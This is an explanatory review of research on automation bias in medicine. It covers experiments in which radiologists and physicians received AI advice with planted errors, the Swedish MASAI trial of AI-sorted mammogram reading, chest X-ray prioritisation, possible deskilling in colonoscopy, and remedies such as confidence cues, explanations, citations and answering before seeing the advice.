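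For half of the images, a ten-second countdown put the experts under time pressure. The AI's weight rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it, and the weight of the expert's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Each condition had 19 negative consultations out of 280, but their average error was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With only 19 cases in each condition, that difference could easily be due to chance.

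The experts also felt more confident with the AI. Greater confidence when working alone was associated with slightly less reliance on the AI, and greater confidence when using it with more reliance. An employer who asks staff how sure they are of an AI-assisted answer may therefore be measuring how much they relied on the AI. Similarly, when radiology residents in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* changed their confidence but not their rating, their main stated reason was that they trusted the AI over their own first judgement.

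### The wording and frequency of messages

Designers could try to reduce these errors by changing what the software displays. Dratsch and colleagues suggest showing users how confident the system is. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) tested a simple version of this idea with 152 non-experts from a university's research panel. Each person looked for cancer in 300 mammograms, 30 of which showed cancer.

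The software's output appeared as a message next to the image. It wrongly gave no warning for ten of the 30 cancers and wrongly warned about 90 of the 270 healthy images. The researchers varied the wording and whether a message appeared on every image:

| | Message only for suspected cancer | Message on every image |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Absent" |
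| Uncertain | "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Likely" or "Cancer Not Likely" |

People missed more cancers overall when every image had a message. An explicit all-clear seems to have discouraged searching more than the absence of a warning did. People missed the fewest cancers with the version that displayed "Cancer Present" on images with suspected cancers and no message on the others. False alarms did not differ significantly between the four versions.

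The uncertain wording reduced over-reliance, which Patterson and Kunar measured as the difference in errors between images with and without a warning. But it did not reduce missed cancers overall, and people were worse at telling cancerous images from healthy ones. When "Cancer Likely" appeared only for suspected cancers, people missed more of the cancers that had a warning than of those that had none. The researchers could not explain this, but it shows that measured over-reliance can fall because people make less use of correct warnings.

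The measure also can't show how much of the difference in missed cancers was harmful, because the experiment had no group working without the software. Cancer was present in 18% of images with a warning, compared with 5% of those without one. People trying to make as few errors as possible should have been more willing to report cancer when they saw a warning, and so would have missed more of the cancers without one.

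The results support the researchers' recommendation to test, with radiologists, an alert that appears only for suspected cancer. They are weaker evidence against displaying confidence levels, because "likely" appeared on every warning and so didn't help users decide which ones to doubt. A good probability score would separate strong warnings from weak ones.

### What experience protects against

In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists followed fewer of the wrong suggestions, and the more experienced pathologists relied less on AI. But Alberdi and colleagues found that CAD mainly helped weaker readers detect easy cancers, and could make the strongest readers worse at detecting difficult ones. The screening readers whose sensitivity fell to 39% were also highly experienced.

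Part of the difference may come from the kind of error. When software marks something that isn't cancer, an expert can examine the spot and reject it. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested false alarms for aneurysms, weak bulges in the brain's arteries. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans as unremarkable without AI but only 23% when it gave a false alarm, while very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. Similarly, when the simulated AI suggested too high a BI-RADS category, the inexperienced radiologists had an average bias score of 4.0, compared with 1.2 for the very experienced.

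When software leaves a cancer unmarked, the reader has no spot to examine, and a strong reader's sensitivity can fall further than a weak reader's. Suppose a strong reader working alone finds 70% of difficult cancers and a weak one finds 10%. If the missing marks lead each of them to overlook half of the cancers they would have found, sensitivity falls by 35 percentage points for the strong reader and by only five for the weak one.

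The CAD result for strong and weak readers is tentative because it comes from an exploratory analysis. Readers with unusually high or low scores on one test tend to score closer to the average on the next, even if nothing else has changed. Grouping readers by their unaided scores could therefore create some of the pattern. This effect does not explain why difficult cancers became harder to detect with CAD, since it should have made them appear easier to detect.

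These results bear on a staffing proposal, discussed by Patterson and Kunar, to send images that software flags to experienced readers and leave the rest to junior staff. They object that less experienced readers may depend more on the software and so miss the cancers it failed to flag. The proposal would also assign experts to the false alarms, which they handle well, and take them away from the unmarked cancers, which they are more likely than junior staff to find.

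## AI that sorts screening mammograms for human readers

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. According to a 2008 meta-analysis, the second reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, or about one for every 2,300 women. Many countries are short of breast radiologists, so programmes would like to reserve the second reading for the mammograms that need it most, and AI could pick these out.

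The experiments with planted errors suggest that this is risky, because a radiologist working alone would have nobody to catch the mistakes that the software causes. But in a large Swedish trial, radiologists who worked this way found more cancers with little more than half the usual number of readings. The trial is the strongest evidence so far for giving software more of the work.

### How the trial divided the readings

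Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the interim report of the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. A commercial system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The second radiologist could see the first one's assessment, as was already normal practice in the region.

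Radiologists saw the risk score before they began reading. The software marked suspicious areas only on mammograms with scores of 8 to 10, and the marks stayed hidden until the radiologist turned them on at the end of the reading. The software also flagged the riskiest 1%, and radiologists had instructions to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false positive. They could take difficult cases to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided together.

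Two decisions were therefore automated to different degrees. The software determined how many people would read each mammogram, without needing anyone's approval. It only supplied information for the decision to recall a woman, and at least one radiologist looked at every mammogram.

In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read.

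### Workload, cancers found and interval cancers

The researchers randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the results at screening. The latest publication, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), adds the interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years.

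| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

The number of readings fell by 44%. In the AI group, radiologists read every mammogram once and gave a second reading to the 3,800 with a score of 10 and the 368 that the software failed to score. Consensus meetings account for nearly all the remaining readings. The researchers did not measure time, but at 50 readings an hour, which Lång and colleagues take as typical, the saving comes to about 970 hours.

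Radiologists with AI also found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false positives. They found more invasive cancers (270, against 217 without AI). By contrast, in a study that Lång and colleagues cite, older detection software increased the detection of in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, but not of invasive ones.

The result for interval cancers is less certain. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents it as a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more, so the trial met its goal of showing that AI was not much worse, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

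Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Two randomised groups of the same size should have about the same number of cancers, so the drop in interval cancers explains only a small part of the extra 76. Some of the rest would probably have been found at the next screening round, a year or two later. Others may be cases of overdiagnosis.

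Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, the type most likely to be harmless. But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in grade I, the least aggressive, which rose from 67 to 100. Fewer cancers in the AI group at the next screening round would support the first explanation.

### Good results from readers who can be misled

Software that misleads radiologists when it is wrong can still help them on average if it is wrong rarely enough. Suppose it flags 90 of every 100 cancers. The flags help readers find 85% of those 90 instead of 75%, but the absence of a flag reduces detection of the other ten from 70% to 40%. Readers then find nine more of the flagged cancers and three fewer of the unflagged ones. If the software flagged only 70 of the 100, they would find seven more and nine fewer. Experimenters who plant errors deliberately include many cases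 where the software misleads readers, and such cases are far rarer in a screening programme.

The interim results suggest that Transpara missed few of the cancers that radiologists could see:

| Risk score | Mammograms | Cancers found | Mammograms per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |

These figures make the software look somewhat better than it is, because they count only the cancers that radiologists found, and a radiologist who saw a low score may have been less likely to find one. Lång and colleagues also cite earlier studies that tested the same version on past mammograms, which had been read without its scores. In those studies, 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10, but only 45% of interval cancers did.

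Lång and colleagues wanted the trial's scores to influence readers. They write that their aim was "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected radiologists to recall fewer healthy women when they knew the risk was low, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high. This is sensible if the scores are accurate, because a faint shadow deserves more suspicion in a group where one woman in 14 has cancer than in a group where one in 5,000 does.

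Readers did not recall every woman the AI flagged. In the interim results, they recalled 189 of the 490 women in the riskiest 1%, and 136 of those 189 had cancer. Automatically recalling all 490 would have increased total recalls by about a third.

The comparison was also with ordinary double reading, which misses cancers too. Hernström and colleagues describe two studies, from Sweden and Hungary, in which adding AI in other ways raised detection by only 4% to 5%. They suggest that different software and the way radiologists used it may explain the smaller gains.

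### Complacency the trial could not detect

Lång and colleagues concluded that access to AI did not seem to cause harmful automation bias, because the false-positive rate was unchanged. The unchanged rate is evidence against one kind of commission error, recalling healthy women because the software flagged them. It provides little evidence about omission errors, in which a radiologist overlooks a cancer because the score is low.

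Such errors could exist even though the AI group did better overall. Readers with AI may have missed some cancers they would otherwise have found, but found a larger number of others with the help of the marks. The trial cannot separate the effect of seeing a low score from the effects of the marks and of losing the second reader, because no group read the mammograms with the same division of labour but without seeing the scores.

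Interval cancers are a weak measure of complacency because many are not visible at screening. ecancer reports that radiologists could have spotted an estimated 20% to 30% of them on the previous mammogram. For the AI group, that would be 16 to 25 cancers, too few to show a moderate effect.

Better evidence may come from two analyses that Lång described to Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. Her team is running the software on the control group's mammograms, which will let the researchers compare how both groups of readers did on mammograms with low scores. They are also reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible. If readers in the AI group overlooked visible cancers with low scores more often than readers in the control group did, the scores would be a likely cause, although losing the second reader could have the same effect.

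The conditions of the trial may also have kept readers alert. Because of the die, radiologists spent about half their sessions reading without AI, which they would not do once a programme had adopted AI. Most were also very experienced. Lång and colleagues themselves warn that if studies show AI to be safe, readers may come to rely on it too much.

Readers' use of the software may have changed during the trial. Among roughly the last quarter of the women, radiologists found 94 cancers in the AI group and 59 in the control group (the final counts minus the interim ones), a much larger gap than in the interim results. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists were learning to work with AI, and perhaps trusting it more after seeing test results for women they had recalled. The numbers are small enough that chance may have contributed. If trust did grow, it probably helped readers detect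 cancers that the software flagged, but it could also make them less careful with mammograms it scored low.

Reading mammograms with low scores is also the kind of uneventful monitoring that Bainbridge thought people do badly. At 50 readings an hour, a radiologist who read only mammograms with scores of 1 to 7 would find one cancer in about 100 hours.

### Putting chest X-rays in order

MASAI used AI to decide how many people read each image. Hospitals can also use AI only to decide the order in which images are read. NICE requires a clinician to also review any chest X-ray that AI analyses for suspected lung cancer, so a patient whose cancer the software misses could still be diagnosed.

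Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, tested such a system in LungIMPACT, a trial at five NHS trusts. *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, an interview study conducted alongside the trial, explains that the researchers randomised weekdays instead of patients. On some days staff immediately reported the X-rays the AI had flagged, and on the others they followed the usual routine. According to the trial's ISRCTN entry, staff had the AI's findings every day, and only the timing of their reporting differed.

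*AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*, from the NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre, reports results for 93,326 X-rays. The median time to a radiologist's report fell from 47 hours to 34. But the 558 patients with lung cancer waited a median of 44 days for a diagnosis with prioritisation and 46 days without it, which was not a significant difference. Stage at diagnosis was also similar.

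Even if all 13 hours had carried through to the diagnosis, they would have shortened a 46-day wait by only about 1%. Most of the delay came after the report, while patients waited for CT scans, clinic appointments and specialists' meetings, so reordering the reading list could do little to reduce it. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis* reports that the researchers advise against using AI to reorder the list in this setting.

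The trial also shows that clinician review is a limited safeguard. The AI flagged the X-rays of 53 patients with cancer in whom the radiologist reported nothing abnormal. Their median wait for a diagnosis was 106 days, against 38 days for patients whose X-rays both had judged abnormal. The researchers think doctors could have diagnosed some of the 53 earlier.

Some of this may be under-reliance, but the AI's flags were often hard to act on. The AI and the radiologist disagreed on 30% of X-rays, about 28,000, so most disagreements cannot have involved a missed cancer. The trial also cannot show whether the software made readers more or less accurate, because they had the AI's findings every day of the trial.

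The researchers would like a flag to trigger a CT booking, a clinical review and a specialist referral before the patient leaves the department. That would address the real delay, but it would also turn a tool that sorts X-rays into one that starts further tests. Each false flag would then use up a scan as well as a few minutes of a radiologist's time.

### When a human check makes things worse

A more radical view is that the problem lies in the human check itself. People stay alert when a system makes obvious mistakes, and they don't need to check one that is clearly better than they are. The danger is greatest in between, when a system is good enough that people stop watching but still makes errors they could have caught. On this view, telling people to be vigilant won't help. Organisations should wait for clearly superior systems, or let software handle the parts of a task it does better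 without supervision, so that people can do real work of their own on the other parts.

Software seems able to take over reading mammograms with low scores. In the interim results, scores of 1 to 7 accounted for about two-thirds of the readings in the AI group but only six of its 244 cancers. If the AI had cleared these women without a radiologist, screening would have missed 2.5% of the cancers. Radiologists could have spent some of the time saved on X-rays and scans of patients with symptoms, who are much more likely to have disease.

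However, the software rated those six cancers as low risk, and a person found them. Software can be better than radiologists on average and still be worse at recognising certain cancers. For example, Hernström and colleagues report that radiologists with AI found 31 invasive lobular cancers, against 40 in the control group. That difference could easily be chance, but if the software did have such a weakness, removing the only human reader would leave no radiologist to catch the cancers it missed. Jessie Gommers, the first author of the final results, told ecancer that the trial does not support replacing professionals with AI, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

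The claim that poor systems keep people alert is also uncertain. In a flight simulator study by Parasuraman and colleagues, less reliable software did not make people significantly less complacent.

The claim that people can make a good system worse has firmer support, and simple arithmetic shows how it happens. Let p be the share of outputs that are wrong, d the share of those that the person corrects, and u the share of right outputs that the person rejects. The check improves accuracy only if:

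p × d > (1 − p) × u

A person who corrects half of the software's wrong outputs and rejects 2% of its right ones would raise accuracy from 90% to 93.2%, but would lower it from 98% to about 97%. The person is equally careful in both cases, but the more accurate software leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to reject by mistake.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments that measured how people alone, AI alone and the two together performed on many tasks, as MIT Sloan reports. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of people or AI alone. Combinations worked best in creative tasks and in tasks where people outperformed the AI. Clark (2024), in a summary of the same name, gives the example of detecting fake reviews, where the AI alone was 73% accurate and giving people the final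 decision lowered accuracy.

This supports letting a clearly better system decide alone, at least when all errors matter equally. It does not show that people do worse with AI than without it, since a person using AI can do worse than the AI alone and still do better than they would unaided. It also does not show that the danger is greatest when the AI is moderately reliable. Showing that would require experiments in which the same people worked with software at several levels of accuracy, from clearly below their own to clearly above it.

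In the MASAI trial, radiologists with AI outperformed pairs of radiologists without it. The trial had no group in which AI decided alone, so it does not show whether the radiologists improved on the AI. They rejected many of the highest-risk flags, which suggests that they prevented false positives that an automatic recall system would have to avoid in some other way.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that many experiments prevent people from learning how to work with AI, and may therefore underestimate what people and AI can achieve together. The MASAI radiologists had many months to learn, and the growing gap in cancer detection fits this argument. But radiologists learn much faster when to doubt a flag than when to doubt a low score, because test results soon show whether a recalled woman has cancer, while a missed cancer may not appear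 for up to two years.

### Losing the skill to check

A person can serve as a check on AI only while they can still find errors. Researchers in Poland tested whether doctors who used AI during colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel) became worse at finding adenomas without it. Adenomas are growths that can turn into cancer, and the adenoma detection rate is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one.

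*AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds*, by Reiss, describes a study of four centres between September 2021 and March 2022. The centres introduced AI in late 2021, and after that patients had colonoscopies with or without it at random. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after its introduction.

The detection rate in these unaided examinations fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to HMP Global Learning Network, with a confidence interval for the drop of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Bengio and colleagues appear to cite this result as a fall of about 6%, but the drop is six percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate. In a statistical model that also adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after exposure to AI. That would reduce a rate of 28.4% to about 21.5%, so differences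 in age and sex do not explain the drop.

Other differences between the earlier and later periods might explain the decline. Random assignment began only after AI was introduced, so it does not make the two periods comparable. Patients in the later period may have had fewer adenomas, or doctors may have had more patients to examine each day. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. Scimex notes that the researchers also acknowledged the limits of an observational study.

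If AI was the cause, the doctors may have changed their habits rather than lost skill. They may have got used to a system that highlighted suspicious areas, and searched less carefully when it was off. A few months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose an ability, and the researchers wrote of an effect on doctors' behaviour. A change of habit might be easier to reverse than a loss of ability, and following the same doctors for longer would help distinguish the two.

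Published replies disagree about what to expect. A letter by Levartovsky and Kopylov cites earlier research on automation bias, but that research mostly concerns people who have advice in front of them, and these doctors had none. An editorial on a different study, by Okumura and colleagues, takes the opposite view in its title, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. AI could plausibly teach doctors to recognise adenomas they used to overlook, so the effect may depend on whether they learn from the marks or rely on them instead of searching.

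Some loss of unaided skill could be acceptable if AI were always available and clearly better. In many trials, doctors detected more adenomas with AI, so patients may benefit overall. But software fails, as it did for a few hundred mammograms in MASAI, and a reader who is the only check on a low score needs enough skill to disagree with it.

A screening programme could protect that skill by keeping some sessions without AI. If two radiologists read a tenth of mammograms unaided, the reduction in readings would shrink only from 44% to about 40%, based on MASAI's figures. The programme could also compare the two kinds of session to see whether unaided readers were getting worse. However, radiologists would find about 14 fewer cancers per 10,000 women in the unaided sessions if the trial's difference held. Running the AI after the radiologists had recorded their decisions could recover some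 of those cancers and show the readers what they had missed.

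## Doctors given chatbot advice with planted errors

A doctor who asks a chatbot about a patient gets a diagnosis and usually a fluent argument for it. Checking the advice means thinking through the case again, because there is no image to compare it with, as there is when software marks a mammogram. Chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), which produce text from patterns learned from other text. Researchers have tested how well doctors catch LLMs' mistakes, and whether confidence signals, explanations or a different order of work would help.

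### Three wrong recommendations in six

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) wrote the protocol for *Trust or Verify?*, a trial to measure automation bias among physicians who use ChatGPT. They reported the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participants practised in Pakistan and had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients from short written descriptions. They could choose to consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary reference sources.

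Half of the physicians received recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Three doctors who did not know which group a physician belonged to then scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed-advice group. These averages include three vignettes on which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the physicians with flawed advice scored about 62% on the other three, 23 points below the control group. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The rest could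 not have been misled by its advice, so the drop among those who consulted it was probably larger, at around 33 points.

The raw gap in the main score is 11.6 points, but the researchers' main result is an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 9.1 to 18.9; 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint). An adjusted difference estimates what the gap would have been if the groups had been alike in other respects that affect the score. Chance can easily leave two groups of 22 unequal. For example, suppose experienced physicians score 10 points higher than the rest, and 16 of the 22 physicians given flawed advice were experienced, against 11 of the 22 in the control group. The extra experience would raise the flawed-advice group's average by about 2.3 points and hide that much of the harm, so the adjusted gap would be 13.9 points.

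The trial's abstract does not list what the researchers adjusted for, so experience is only an example of a possible factor. Adjustment also widened the gap in first-choice diagnoses, from 14.4 points to 18.3, as would be expected if the group given flawed advice started with some advantage. The unadjusted gap is large enough that the conclusion does not depend on the adjustment.

### Wrong advice from any source

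Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. A doctor who hears the wrong diagnosis from a respected colleague, or reads it in a referral letter, may also do worse. On this view, the trial shows that bad advice is harmful, but not that physicians deferred to it because a machine produced it. This is a problem for the trial's stated aim, because its registration, *Trust or Verify?*, describes a method that "precisely quantifies automation bias".

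The study lacks a control group that receives the same flawed recommendations, word for word, under the name of a human colleague. A matching group given error-free advice under the colleague's name would supply the baseline. If the errors lowered scores by 14 points under either name, the fact that ChatGPT is a machine made no difference. If they lowered scores by 14 points under ChatGPT's name and by eight under a colleague's, six points would be due to the named source. This comparison would still miss any effect of the chatbot's fluent prose, because both versions would have the same wording.

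Like the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, this study had no group without advice, so the gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of useful help. If unaided physicians would have scored 75% on the three flawed vignettes, about 10 points of the 23-point gap would come from lost help and 13 from harm.

The right remedy depends on why the doctor was misled, because a warning about AI will do little for doctors who accept any confident statement. A doctor can also consult a chatbot about every patient, so a chatbot that is no more persuasive than a colleague could still mislead doctors more often.

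One trial in real clinics was more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help with notes by physicians who did not. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, which the researchers took as evidence that physicians had not just adopted the chatbot's text. But the comparison did not track individual errors, and a few wrong statements could get through even if the notes looked alike on average.

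### A traffic light beside the advice

The same team then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They gave 72 physicians with AI training six vignettes and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, every physician received recommendations with errors for three of the six vignettes. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a red, amber or green light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three LLMs of different families.

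Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The cues probably help under these conditions, though the benefit could be small. Because the physicians saw both cues together, the trial can't show whether the benefit came from the general reminder, the individual ratings or both. In the checking formula, the reminder gives users an estimate of how often the tool is wrong, while the ratings show them where to focus their checking.

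The overall score also can't show whether the cues reduced over-reliance only by increasing under-reliance. A gain of 15 points on the vignettes with wrong advice and no change on the others would produce almost the same average as a gain of 20 and a loss of five. The difference matters because half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong, far more than a doctor would tolerate in practice. A gain of 20 and a loss of five would raise the average score by 7.5 points in the trial, but would lower it by 2.5 if only one recommendation in ten were wrong.

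Planted errors may also be unusually easy for a second model to spot. Someone inserted them into otherwise sound advice, so models that can produce the right answer should rate the recommendation poorly. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, other models trained on similar text may make the same one and show a green light, which would give the doctor two automated assessments in favour of the wrong diagnosis.

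In a smaller experiment, reported in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian and Bayrak (2025) tested 28 health professionals on breast cancer decisions. When the system's confidence scores were high, participants trusted it more but relied on it too much, which reduced their diagnostic accuracy. Low scores reduced trust and agreement with the system, and made participants take longer.

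A signal like this moves reliance from cases with low scores to cases with high ones, so it need not increase under-reliance overall. The shift helps if the scores are calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites evidence that modern neural networks are often poorly calibrated. It also cites a medical study in which AI with confidence scores improved diagnosis more than AI without them, so imperfect scores can still be useful.

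### Explanations in radiology

Another remedy is to show the reasons for a recommendation, so that the doctor can judge them. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this in 2026 with 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked alone, and the others received advice from the model GPT-4 in one of three formats. The first gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation, the second ranked five possible diagnoses with a short comment on each, and the third reasoned step by step to one diagnosis. The researchers left GPT-4's own mistakes in place instead of planting any.

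Radiologists with step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate. They scored 12.2 percentage points above the control group, 7.2 above those with the plain answer and 9.7 above those with the list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists recognise when the model was wrong. Their figures for how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model only partly support this:

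| Advice | Right diagnosis, right reasons | Right diagnosis, wrong reasons | Wrong diagnosis, right reasons | Wrong diagnosis, wrong reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| Ranked list | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step by step | 90.8% | 94.0% | No cases | 30.4% |

Radiologists accepted a wrong diagnosis about as often when it came with faulty step-by-step reasoning (30.4%) as when it came as a plain answer (30.6%). They also accepted 94.0% of correct diagnoses that came with faulty reasoning, so they seem to have judged the conclusion more than the steps. The step-by-step format did not reduce over-reliance compared with a plain answer, but it did not increase under-reliance.

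The step-by-step format's advantage may have come partly from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its diagnoses as well as its explanations, and it was right in 80% of cases, compared with 75% for the plain answer. When the researchers controlled for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists with the step-by-step format still did better. When they kept only the cases where all the formats were right or all were wrong, the advantage was no longer significant, but they point out that this analysis discards the cases in which the advice made the most difference.

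The ranked list did worst. Radiologists accepted its first diagnosis in most cases where that diagnosis was wrong, and they were also slightly less likely to accept a correct one. In one case, a woman who had been blind in one eye for years had a mass behind it and tumours in her liver. The step-by-step answer correctly identified melanoma of the eye. The list offered metastatic carcinoma and four other conditions, but not melanoma. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so doctors stop considering others.

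This result fits poorly with the advice to give users information instead of a recommendation, since a list leaves more of the choice to the doctor. But the list's first answer was wrong in only seven cases, the plain answer in five and the step-by-step answer in four. The formats were wrong on different patients, so some of the gap between 80% and 30% may reflect differences in how hard the cases were.

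### Explanations of skin diagnoses

A study of skin diagnosis published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 allows a cleaner comparison because it added explanations to a prediction instead of asking the model for a new one. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that Orson Xu of Columbia University led the study, which had nearly 800 participants, from lay people to primary care physicians. Some saw only the AI's prediction, while others also saw similar images or an explanation written by an LLM.

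Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that when the AI was right, explanations raised lay people's accuracy by 13.4%, more than the prediction alone did. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with explanations and by 14.6% without them. Explanations also made them more confident in wrong answers. Explanations therefore reduced lay people's under-reliance on the AI but increased their over-reliance, which a safeguard should reduce. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* notes that vague or generic explanations were often the most convincing. Such explanations contain few claims that a reader could find to be false.

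Physicians resisted wrong advice much better. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that incorrect AI advice did not mislead them, while the Columbia account says the effect shrank sharply with training but did not disappear. Adding explanations to the AI's prediction did not make physicians more accurate. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with explanations and by 25.8% with the prediction alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. But explanations did make their confidence a better guide to whether they were right, which could help a doctor decide when to ask for a second opinion.

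### Citations and the cost of checking

An explanation can give a user a reason to believe advice without making it easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking easier. A paragraph arguing that a drug is safe for a patient with kidney disease takes effort to verify, because the doctor still has to look up the dose. With a link to the relevant line of the prescribing guide, the doctor can check it in a few seconds. In principle, this is the best kind of remedy, because easier checking can help doctors reject more wrong advice and accept more right advice.

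People do not always check, however, even when checking is easy. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, cite an experiment in which users clicked on a chatbot's sources only 22% to 28% of the time. In their own study, 208 online workers judged an AI's fact-checks and could open the evidence on the same screen. Participants found the evidence the most useful information whether the AI was right or wrong. But they used it less when the AI also gave an explanation in prose, partly relying on the explanation instead.

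In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an LLM's answer with the sources it cited. They judged whether each source supported the LLM's answer, then gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 of their wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

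Citations increased accuracy partly by showing physicians which advice to accept. The model was right on 92.9% of questions where most of the physicians who rated them found a supportive citation, and on 65.8% of the others. But the apparent support also made its mistakes more persuasive, as the cases where exactly one of the two was right at first show:

| Physician's view of the citations | Gave up a right answer when the model was wrong | Stayed wrong when the model was right |
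|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 15 of 23 (65%) | 28 of 121 (23%) |
| None supports the answer | 2 of 25 (8%) | 33 of 50 (66%) |

Supportive citations were thus associated with less under-reliance and more over-reliance, and unsupportive ones with the opposite. By distrusting unsupported advice, physicians kept 23 right answers but missed 33 corrections. The counts imply that someone who copied every answer from the model would have been right in 87.5% of cases, about five percentage points more than the physicians with its help. But this comparison counts all errors equally, and missing a melanoma is far worse than most errors.

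The table does not prove that the citations caused the difference. No group saw the model's answers without citations, and physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more willing to say that its source supported it. The 65% also comes from only 23 decisions. Still, the result shows a weakness of citations as a safeguard. Checking whether a source supports an answer takes less work than checking whether the answer is right, and physicians can easily treat the first check as if it were the second.

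### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing is a design that makes people think about a decision before they can rely on a machine's answer. In its simplest form, the doctor records a diagnosis before seeing the advice. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that such designs reduce over-reliance. Similarly, in the skin study, showing explanations before people had formed their own view increased reliance on the AI.

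The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all answered before seeing the model's advice, but they still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that the model contradicted with a wrong one. They also stayed wrong in 61 of the 171 cases where the model could have corrected them. No comparison group saw the advice from the start, so we can't tell how much answering first affected either figure.

Answering before seeing an AI's advice may make people less willing to change their answers. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered difficult questions alone, then saw an AI's prediction, then an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone and 49.8% after the prediction, though the researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time. The explanation increased confidence but not accuracy. The odds that participants would adopt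 a conflicting recommendation fell by about 42% for each additional point on the scale measuring confidence in their first answer.

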